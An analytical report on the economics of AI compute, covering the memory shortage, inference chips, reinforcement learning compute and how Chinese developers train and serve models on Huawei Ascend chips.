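In July 2026 Satoshi Matsuoka, of Japan's RIKEN research institute, published a scenario analysis of how the memory shortage affects newcomers. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, compares a company that buys GB300 chips now with one that already owns H100s. The unit is the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out of memory, because memory speed usually limits how fast a model can write its answers:

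cost per petabyte = [P·k/(8,760·T) + power + operations] / (3.6·B·η)

P is the price of the chip, k = 1.5 accounts for the server, network and building, and the owner writes off the cost over T = 4 years. B is the memory speed in terabytes a second, and η is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Staff and maintenance cost $0.25 an hour.

For a GB300 at $55,000, the write-off is $2.35 an hour and everything else is about $0.40. The chip moves 15.8 petabytes an hour, so each petabyte costs $0.174. For the H100, Matsuoka leaves out the write-off because the owner has already paid for the chip. That leaves $0.32 an hour for 6 petabytes, or $0.054 each. The newcomer therefore pays 3.2 times as much per petabyte. In Matsuoka's scenarios, the gap falls to about 1.9 times in 2027, when Nvidia's next generation arrives. It then widens to about 3 times by the end of the decade, or more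 than 4 if the shortage lasts, because the owners will have paid off their newer chips too.

The 3.2 ratio depends heavily on the GB300's purchase price, and at $40,000 it would be 2.5. It also compares the newcomer's full cost with the owner's running cost. At the $25,000 that Huang says Nvidia charged, an H100 would cost $0.23 per petabyte with the write-off included, which is more than the GB300. The newcomer therefore gets a better chip for its money than the owner did. The owner's advantage is that it paid earlier, though on Matsuoka's own schedule it has not finished writing off most of its chips, since most H100s were less than four years old in July.

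An owner that uses its H100s itself also gives up the rent they could bring in. At $2.74 an hour, that is about $0.45 per petabyte, more than twice the newcomer's cost. At present rents, both companies can make money. The advantage would matter if rents collapsed, because the owner could keep operating at prices that would put the newcomer out of business.

Old chips matter much less for training at the frontier. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a company's fleet grew at that rate, chips more than four years old would provide under 3% of its compute, and chips more than two years old would provide 16%. Even if the company had paid off all the chips older than two years, its average cost of compute would be only about 11% below the newcomer's. Like the newcomer, the leaders have to buy most of their compute at current prices, though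 their long-term contracts may get them better prices.

Matsuoka also considers a newcomer that designs its own chip. This removes Nvidia's margin and cuts hardware costs by 20 to 35%, but the newcomer still has to buy memory from the same three suppliers, probably later and at a higher price than larger customers. With ordinary execution, its costs end up about the same as if it had bought Nvidia's chips. Matsuoka gives such a venture a 25% chance of success and a 41% chance of loss, but these are personal judgments. Matsuoka drafted the paper and built its models with Anthropic's Claude, had ChatGPT review it, and says that both companies have a stake in the paper's subject.

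Matsuoka estimates that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030 if memory prices return to normal in 2028, and to $38 billion if they don't. Both cases assume the same growth in compute, so a lasting memory shortage alone would more than double the cost of reaching the frontier in 2030.

### High prices and new factories

Margins of 80% should attract investment. Samsung plans to spend about $58 billion on its chip business in 2026. Micron expects capital spending of about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect more in 2027.

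Other companies could also take work from TSMC. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging firms are adding capacity and that Intel offers a rival technology called EMIB. Samsung expects to more than double its orders for 2-nanometer chips this year and has begun installing equipment at its factory in Taylor, Texas. Axios reports that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about a chip of its own. But Samsung expects its more advanced lines to run at over 100% of capacity next year, and TSMC says no other company can yet mass-produce five-reticle packages.

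| New supply | Expected date |
|---|---|
| SK hynix's M15X memory plant at full capacity | End of 2026 |
| New TSMC 3-nanometer plant in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC's second Arizona plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| CoWoS at 200,000 or more wafers a month | 2027, according to market talk |
| Another Tainan plant, and TSMC's second in Japan | 2028 |
| Significant new memory supply | 2028 at the earliest, according to Samsung |

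The dates suggest that packaging and processors will become easier to get before memory does. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. It has an interest in saying so while it negotiates contracts, but a rough calculation gives a similar date. It expects the industry's DRAM sales to grow about 25% in 2027, as fast as supply allows. At that rate, output doubles in a little over three years, so a supplier with orders for twice what it can make would catch up around the end of 2029 even if demand stopped growing. HBM output can grow faster, but only by taking wafers from other memory.

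Memory makers also have reason to be careful, because they have built too much in past booms and lost heavily afterwards. SK hynix is bringing forward construction of new factory buildings, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

Contract prices for 2028, which Micron is already negotiating, will be the earliest useful sign of whether the memory shortage is easing. If they are lower than the 2027 prices, or if memory makers stop asking for deposits, it is. A return from eight layers to twelve would be another sign, because designers would no longer have to ration memory. If the forecasts are right, TSMC should also be packaging at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2027.

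### Whether small buyers get relief first or last

New capacity will mostly reach large buyers first. Samsung wants 60 to 70% of its 2030 capacity under long-term contracts, which would give big customers a claim on output from unfinished factories. SK hynix plans to adjust the rest of its capacity to market conditions, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*. While memory is scarce, that means selling it to the buyers who pay most.

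If supply overtook demand, small buyers could benefit sooner. Large customers would still have to pay for what they had ordered, while memory not under contract got cheaper. Cloud companies with more accelerators than they needed would rent them out at lower prices, as they did when H100 rental prices fell steeply after 2023. A small developer could then rent a few thousand chips cheaply within months. But a frontier run would need a hundred thousand or more of the newest chips in one place, and the companies that reserved them years earlier would still get them first.

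## Whether inference chips widen training or only use

A developer that can't get a hundred thousand chips in one place can still run a model for customers, because inference needs far fewer chips at a time. Many of the newest accelerators, including OpenAI's Jalapeño and Google's TPU 8i, are for inference. Competition among them could therefore make AI much cheaper to use without enabling more developers to pretrain frontier models.

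### Why inference is easier to enter

A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so its arithmetic speed matters most. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and speed depends mainly on how fast memory can deliver the parameters, as Schreiber of the German AI company Aleph Alpha explains.

DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on four Nvidia B200s. Together the chips read 32 terabytes a second from memory, and each token uses 37 billion parameters, so a single user could get at most about 860 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, that uses less than half a percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. Serving many users at once uses more of that speed, because the chips can read a parameter once and apply it to several users' tokens. But each user then waits longer, and every conversation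 takes up its own memory. A newcomer can therefore compete in decode by moving data faster, even if its chip does less arithmetic than Nvidia's.

Inference also doesn't need tens of thousands of chips to work in step. In a pretraining run on 100,000 chips, a chip fails about every 26 minutes and interrupts the whole run. At the same failure rate, a rack of 72 chips loses one about every 25 days, and the failure affects only that rack's users. An owner can put racks from several makers in different cities, and their capacity adds up.

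Inference can also use lower precision than training. Training changes each parameter by tiny amounts, thousands of times, and a coarse number format would round many of those changes away. A finished model's parameters no longer change, so a developer can usually store them in 8 bits with little loss of accuracy. Designers of inference chips can therefore use most of the silicon for small 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic units.

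### The main designs and their buyers

Cerebras and Groq, two American companies, designed the chips that differ most from GPUs. Both put the memory on the processor itself, where it is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the memory bandwidth of Groq's chip, the LPU, as 150 terabytes a second. The table shows how many chips of each kind it takes to hold DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per parameter.

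| Chip | Memory | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 192 gigabytes | 8 | 4 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 gigabytes | 21,000 | 16 |
| Groq LPU, Nvidia's current version | 0.5 gigabytes | 150 | About 1,340 |

A Cerebras chip takes up most of a silicon wafer, so one copy of the model needs sixteen wafers. That expense is hard to justify unless customers will pay extra for speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPUs are very good at serving many users at moderate speed but less suited to the fastest responses, which matter in live voice conversations, for example. OpenAI already runs a small coding model on Cerebras chips and is evaluating both designs for fast responses.

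Groq is no longer an independent challenger. Nvidia absorbed its chip design and team in a $20 billion deal, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Buyers who want Groq's LPU now deal with Nvidia, which already sells most of the world's accelerators, so in this case a new design gave them more variety but not another supplier.

Most other inference chips, including the TPU 8i, Jalapeño and Amazon's Inferentia, go to hyperscalers, OpenAI or people who rent them from a cloud provider. Small companies benefit mainly from lower prices for using models.

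No single design is likely to win all of this market. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) shows that the balance of arithmetic, memory speed and memory size a workload needs varies a great deal, for example between a chatbot and an agent that operates a computer. SemiAnalysis found that agents' long conversations fill a GPU's high-bandwidth memory, so the software has to move part of each conversation to slower memory. Chips with very little memory need help from other hardware to run agents.

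### Inference capacity is growing faster than compute

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. An average unit of 8-bit compute therefore does about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as it did a year earlier. The estimate combines Epoch AI's chip sales data with its new Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

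The older measure, H100-equivalents, misses large differences in output. It counts Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, the same as an H100, but Wing Venture Capital's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's. Wing also cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 produced 941 tokens a second in an ordinary eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a rack of 72.

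The 4.6-fold growth probably owes little to the specialized chips. Nvidia still made about two thirds of the compute in Epoch AI's sales estimates at the end of 2025, and its GPUs had become much better at this work. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 did about 20 times as well as the H100's generation on a test that replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can support. Competition from Cerebras and Groq may still have pushed Nvidia to improve faster.

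Any such index also goes out of date quickly, because performance depends so much on software. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 tokens a second on one model in February to 3,660 in May, after three changes to an open-source program.

Cheaper inference is spreading the use of AI. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. But Epoch AI finds in *Is a compute crunch coming* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of inference, and expects the price of frontier models to rise as a result while everyday users move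 to smaller ones.

Inference chips would widen use, and they could also widen part of model development, because developers use a lot of inference to improve their models. They may still leave pretraining as concentrated as before.

### Reinforcement learning as inference

In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate attempts at a task before the developer can train it on them, and generating them is inference.

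Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer learns once from every attempt, writing is only a quarter of the arithmetic. But writing leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Suppose writing reaches 5% of the chips' peak speed and learning reaches 25%. Writing then takes 40 units of chip time (2/0.05) and learning takes 24 (6/0.25), so writing accounts for about five eighths of the total. If the developer learns from only half the attempts, that share rises to more than three quarters.

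These percentages are illustrative, but Epoch AI's researchers make similar assumptions. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining reaches 15 to 35% of peak speed. Because reinforcement learning involves so much inference, they assume it reaches only 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix.

In reinforcement learning, a developer can generate the model's attempts on different chips from those that update its parameters, even in another building. The attempts are text, so they are quick to send back. The updated parameters are larger, but a terabyte takes only 80 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. The two kinds of chip must round numbers in nearly the same way, or the model will learn from attempts slightly different from its own. If they do, any good inference chip can do much of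 the work of reinforcement learning.

How much this matters depends on what share of training goes to reinforcement learning, a figure frontier developers rarely publish. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on it as generally small next to pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* described the labs as "laser focused" on increasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift, from ever-larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token of text, while in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a task may yield only a pass or a fail, so each improvement takes a lot of inference.

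The clearest figure comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor said it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) by Digital Applied, a marketing agency. Digital Applied says the same is now true at frontier labs. Cursor's case is weak evidence for that, because a developer with a small base model needs far less reinforcement learning to exceed the compute used in pretraining. At frontier labs, reinforcement learning could still account for well under half of training compute.

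### Inference in everyday research

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose their spending when they went public. The rest of the research compute spending went to experiments at various sizes, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another.

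Generating synthetic data requires only inference, so a developer can do it on whatever chips are cheapest. Most experiments are small training runs, so they can't run on inference-only chips, but they need far fewer chips than the final training run.

Researchers are also using more inference for their own work. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values that use at the prices outside customers pay, which are higher than OpenAI's real cost. Monthly doubling can't last long, because it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. But if agents do a growing share of the research, a lab with cheap inference can do more research for the same money.

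### Moving customers off training chips

A lab can also serve its customers with inference chips and keep its general-purpose chips for research. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while research had a larger share in 2024. If OpenAI moved half of its serving to chips like Jalapeño and gave the freed GPUs to its researchers, research compute would rise by 50%. Moving all of its serving would double research compute. Anthropic, which used less than a third of its compute for serving in the first half of 2026, would gain less.

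The freed GPUs may be unsuitable for pretraining because serving clusters can be small and far apart, but they would still be useful for experiments and reinforcement learning. The larger doubt is whether any GPUs would be freed, because when customers want more tokens than a lab can supply, the lab may use the new chips to sell more. The extra income could pay for research, though this would help the lab more slowly than freed GPUs would.

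A newcomer gains little from cheaper inference because it has few customers and so few chips to free. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that, $25 billion, still went to serving, a 30% saving would be worth $7.5 billion a year, far more than any small developer's whole budget.

### Starting from someone else's base model

Reinforcement learning gives newcomers their best chance to train models, because they don't have to pretrain one first. They can download an open-weight model and generate attempts at tasks on rented inference chips of any make. They need a tightly connected cluster only to update the model's weights, and it can be much smaller than one for frontier pretraining.

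A free base model saves a newcomer the compute for pretraining and most of the experiments that went into designing the base. Pretraining alone would be only 5 to 11% of research compute, if it is half of the final run and the final run is 10 to 23% of research compute. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders and skip much of the exploration. Z.ai and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million on research compute in the periods studied, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, though Denain and Wu caution that three companies are too few to show how much catching up saves.

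Followers can also train on the outputs of leaders' models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Cheaper access to a frontier model therefore helps followers train rivals, unless the leader detects the practice and cuts them off.

Composer 1.5 shows that reinforcement learning on an existing pretrained model can go far but can become expensive. Cursor scaled up its reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, which Digital Applied attributes to the need for compute for reinforcement learning. Cursor was drawn towards one of the largest owners of compute even though it had a popular product and did not need to pretrain at the frontier.

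The base also limits how good the final model can be. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed models on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. A newcomer can close some of that gap in a specialty such as coding, where it has good tasks and feedback from its users. But the leaders can apply the same methods, with more compute, to a stronger base. So for general-purpose work, cheaper inference probably most helps the labs that already have a strong pretrained model.

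Late-stage developers also depend on others to keep publishing good base models, and the strongest now come from Chinese companies. If Z.ai and its rivals stopped releasing weights, a newcomer would have to build on an aging model or pretrain its own, and inference chips would not help with pretraining.

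## How Chinese developers train on Huawei and other domestic chips

US export controls have pushed the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models toward a second source of chips, led by Huawei's Ascend accelerators. China is therefore the closest thing to a test of building frontier models without Nvidia.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It also blocks sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and has restricted HBM since December 2024. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more memory. A year later Chinese companies still can't buy Nvidia's Blackwell racks, though they can rent advanced chips in data centers abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three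 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

### Which models ran on domestic chips

The table shows the best-documented cases. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training the model.

| Model | Parameters | Domestic chips | Stages run on them | Utilization | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend | All | Over 50% | Detailed paper by Huawei |
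| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | All | 30% | Detailed paper by Huawei |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | Not disclosed | Part of training, stage not specified | Not disclosed | Statement by Huawei |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | 1.6 trillion | More than 50,000, maker not disclosed | All | Not disclosed | Meituan's own account |
| DeepSeek V4 models, trained further in Shenzhen (July 2026) | Up to 1.6 trillion | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Later stages only | Not disclosed | Paper and a city government's statement |

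Huawei's own models are the best documented. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes pretraining a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens. The model uses all its parameters for every token, so the run took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a tenth of the 10^26 that the largest runs have exceeded.

A mixture-of-experts model is harder to train efficiently because the chips have to keep sending tokens to each other. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the same team started at 18.9% utilization on 4,000 chips and reached 30% on 6,000 after reworking the software. That is within the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining at frontier labs. Huawei has an interest in the result, but its engineers seem to have reached about the same utilization as other labs despite using weaker chips.

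LongCat-2.0 is the most important case because its developer, the food delivery company Meituan, doesn't sell chips. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes pretraining on more than 35 trillion tokens without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. Only about 48 billion of the model's parameters are active per token, so the run took about 10^25 operations, no more than Pangu Ultra's. The new achievement was keeping more than 50,000 domestic chips working on one run.

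Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether Meituan's account was plausible. He estimated about 1.7 million chip-days of work, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, which fits Meituan's "millions of accelerator-days". Meituan said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, so Cunningham thinks they were probably similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that many people infer the newer 910C instead. Nobody outside the company can confirm which chips it used or how efficient the run was.

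Meituan reports that LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham finds that the model ranks much lower on outside tests, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. The outside tests are better evidence of its general ability.

DeepSeek's case is more ambiguous. Huawei said DeepSeek used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training, according to Baptista of Reuters, but nobody has published the share, according to Quartz (2026). In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-class GPUs. Cunningham, who analyzes the transcript, concludes that DeepSeek could use these accelerators to serve its customers and do much of its later training, but finds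 no proof that it pretrained V4 on them.

The Shenzhen project (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026) continued training DeepSeek's finished V4 models, partly on texts about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. It updated every parameter, which requires the same kinds of calculation and communication as pretraining. But it ran on at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models*, so it is weak evidence about training on 50,000.

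Other companies have disclosed less. Ríos and colleagues found Ascend chips mentioned in the published training documents of only one notable lab, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips, but GLM-Image is an image generator, which needs far less compute than a leading language model. The speech technology company iFlytek has said since 2025 that it trains its Spark models on domestic chips. Bloomberg reported in March 2025, citing unnamed people, that Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, had used Alibaba's and Huawei's chips to cut training costs by about 20%.

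### DeepSeek's failed run

DeepSeek also had the best-known failure. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI recounts the same episode, but DeepSeek has never confirmed it.

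Huawei had published both Pangu papers by then, so the hardware could already train large models. But Huawei designed its models around its own chip, while DeepSeek had years of code written for Nvidia chips. Companies have little reason to publicize failed runs, so the table probably makes domestic training look more reliable than it is.

### Weak chips and scarce memory

Huawei can't match Nvidia's chips because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't use the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about 10^15 8-bit operations a second, roughly half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which is two generations old.

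By that measure the 950DT is also slower than the older 910C, which is about three quarters as fast as an H100. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the chip to get more working chips from each wafer. The 910C has two logic pieces of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Defects are scattered roughly at random across a wafer, so the share of working pieces falls exponentially as their area grows. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26% of the larger pieces and 45% of the smaller ones would work, so a wafer would yield 1.7 times as much usable silicon. Huawei had less need to save silicon on the 910C because TSMC reportedly made much of its logic.

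Memory limits Huawei even more. China's main memory maker, CXMT, had only begun to produce HBM at the start of 2026. Before the US restrictions took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output this year shows how Huawei has stretched the supply:

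| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei meant the 950PR for prefill, where memory speed matters least. It keeps its scarce HBM for chips that write answers or train models.

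The 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though CXMT is expanding quickly. Smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and still leave Huawei at about 11% of Nvidia's output.

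These figures compare peak speeds. Memory bandwidth matters more for generating answers, and Epoch AI estimates the combined bandwidth of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM at 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical links between the racks, so they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 GPUs in one rack. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures for each chip, Cunningham's estimate that 42 CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts, and a typical power figure for the Nvidia rack.

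| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB300 rack | Huawei compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 292 | 180 | 1.6 times |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 21 terabytes | 2.4 times |
| Memory speed, in terabytes a second | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 times |
| Link speed per chip, in terabytes a second | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 times |
| Power | About 550 kilowatts | About 140 kilowatts | 3.9 times |

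Huawei's system is larger than Nvidia's and has higher rated performance, but it uses about 2.4 times as much electricity per unit of compute. That would be a serious handicap in the United States, where data centers wait years for grid connections. China has abundant electricity, so the number of chips limits it more than power does.

Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, will connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Each has half the computing power of an H100, so together they equal about 4,100 H100s, or 23 of Nvidia's racks. Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and messages between distant chips share links that may be congested. Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to judge how much this slows a training run.

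### Making the software work

Ascend's basic software, CANN, plays the role that CUDA plays for Nvidia's chips but is much less mature. *TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that it often failed to merge small operations in training programs into larger, faster ones, as the software on a GPU would. The paper used AI agents to study how the same program ran on a GPU and rewrite the Ascend version to match, which made four training jobs 1.7 times as fast on average. The result suggests that ordinary Ascend users may be losing considerable speed and that AI agents can recover some of it.

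Huawei's Pangu team instead chose a model design to suit the chip. It simulated about 10,000 designs, because training each one would have cost too much. The simulator predicted the time of a real training step to within about 10%. Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and network speed, so the best design had fewer, wider layers, which give the chips more arithmetic to do for each piece of data they move.

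The team then reduced the time chips spent waiting. It separated traffic between servers from the faster traffic within each server, and ran calculations while messages were in transit. It also moved some intermediate results to the server's ordinary memory and shifted experts between chips when some chips had too much work. Few small developers have the staff to do all this.

DeepSeek now does some of this work for others. On September 30 it released Ascend versions of several of its low-level software libraries. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies compute that DeepSeek can't buy elsewhere, and DeepSeek's demanding models expose faults in Huawei's chips and software. Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI thinks CANN is still years behind CUDA. Both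 views may be right, since a well-staffed lab like DeepSeek can write its own fast code, while developers without such staff depend on the standard tools.

### One large Huawei site

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which Ascend chips Huawei could have installed when each building opened.

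The central estimate for China's Horinger site is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Colossus 2 will probably have grown by then too.

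Horinger could still train a large model using 10^26 operations in about seven weeks if all its 910Cs worked on one run at the 30% utilization that Huawei reported. This assumes 16-bit numbers, which halve the chip's speed, because the 910C has no 8-bit format suited to training. A site with 14 times the compute would finish in three or four days and could spend the rest of the seven weeks on experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute. Chinese developers can probably complete one large training run on domestic chips, but they can't test nearly as many ideas beforehand.

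### DeepSeek's service on Ascend 950 chips

Huawei's chips are much better suited to running models for customers than to training them. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT and said these chips already handled substantial customer traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests over a two-hour period averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

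This was easier than the long inputs suggest. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input tokens during earlier requests, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens for an average request.

DeepSeek also published an estimate that each Ascend chip brings in 117.9 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices. 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) compares this with 318.1 yuan on an unnamed platform and calls the difference a cost advantage. But these figures are income, so the lower one means that an Ascend chip does only about 37% as much work. In Cunningham's model, the ratio is similar, and Nvidia's GB300 produces 2.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens as a 950DT.

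Even so, a weak chip can be profitable when customers want all the tokens it can produce. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000. At $17 an hour, a chip that was always busy would earn that back in about seven weeks, before electricity and other costs. DeepSeek said in April that it expected to charge less for V4-Pro once Huawei made more Ascend 950s, according to Fortune (2026).

Analysts quoted in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) expect DeepSeek to move model serving to Huawei's Ascend chips and use its Nvidia GPUs to develop new models. If Liang's comparison is right, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could free about 4,000 Nvidia GPUs.

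### Do domestic chips keep Chinese labs in the race?

A company that few people thought of as an AI developer trained LongCat-2.0, a competent model of frontier size, without Nvidia chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs could do a pretraining run the size of the one for Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models, from the startup Moonshot, in about 49 days. The range is 33 to 146 days, depending on utilization and on how much time the cluster loses to failures. With a few such clusters, several labs could keep training even if they lost access to American chips.

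But 50,000 chips from Nvidia's GB300 line could do the same run in about five days. Cunningham estimates Nvidia's advantage in frontier training at eight to ten times, which is about three times as large as its advantage in inference. He also finds that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

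Chinese developers can get a good deal of compute from foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the compute that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Even the 2026 figure is more than the combined compute of all the chips Huawei will make that year. Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips that they bought legally, and some reportedly have smuggled ones.

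The evidence suggests that most strong Chinese models still depend on Nvidia chips for pretraining. Domestic chips help mainly by serving customers and doing some of the later training, which frees Nvidia chips for the work that needs them most. They also give labs a fallback if export controls tighten, and are probably already good enough for a few labs to keep training large models at a slower pace.

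The clearest evidence against this view would be DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai pretraining a flagship model on Ascend chips while the company still had Nvidia chips available. The developer would also need to publish the run's length, utilization and number of failures, because a run that took five times as long as planned would be weaker evidence.

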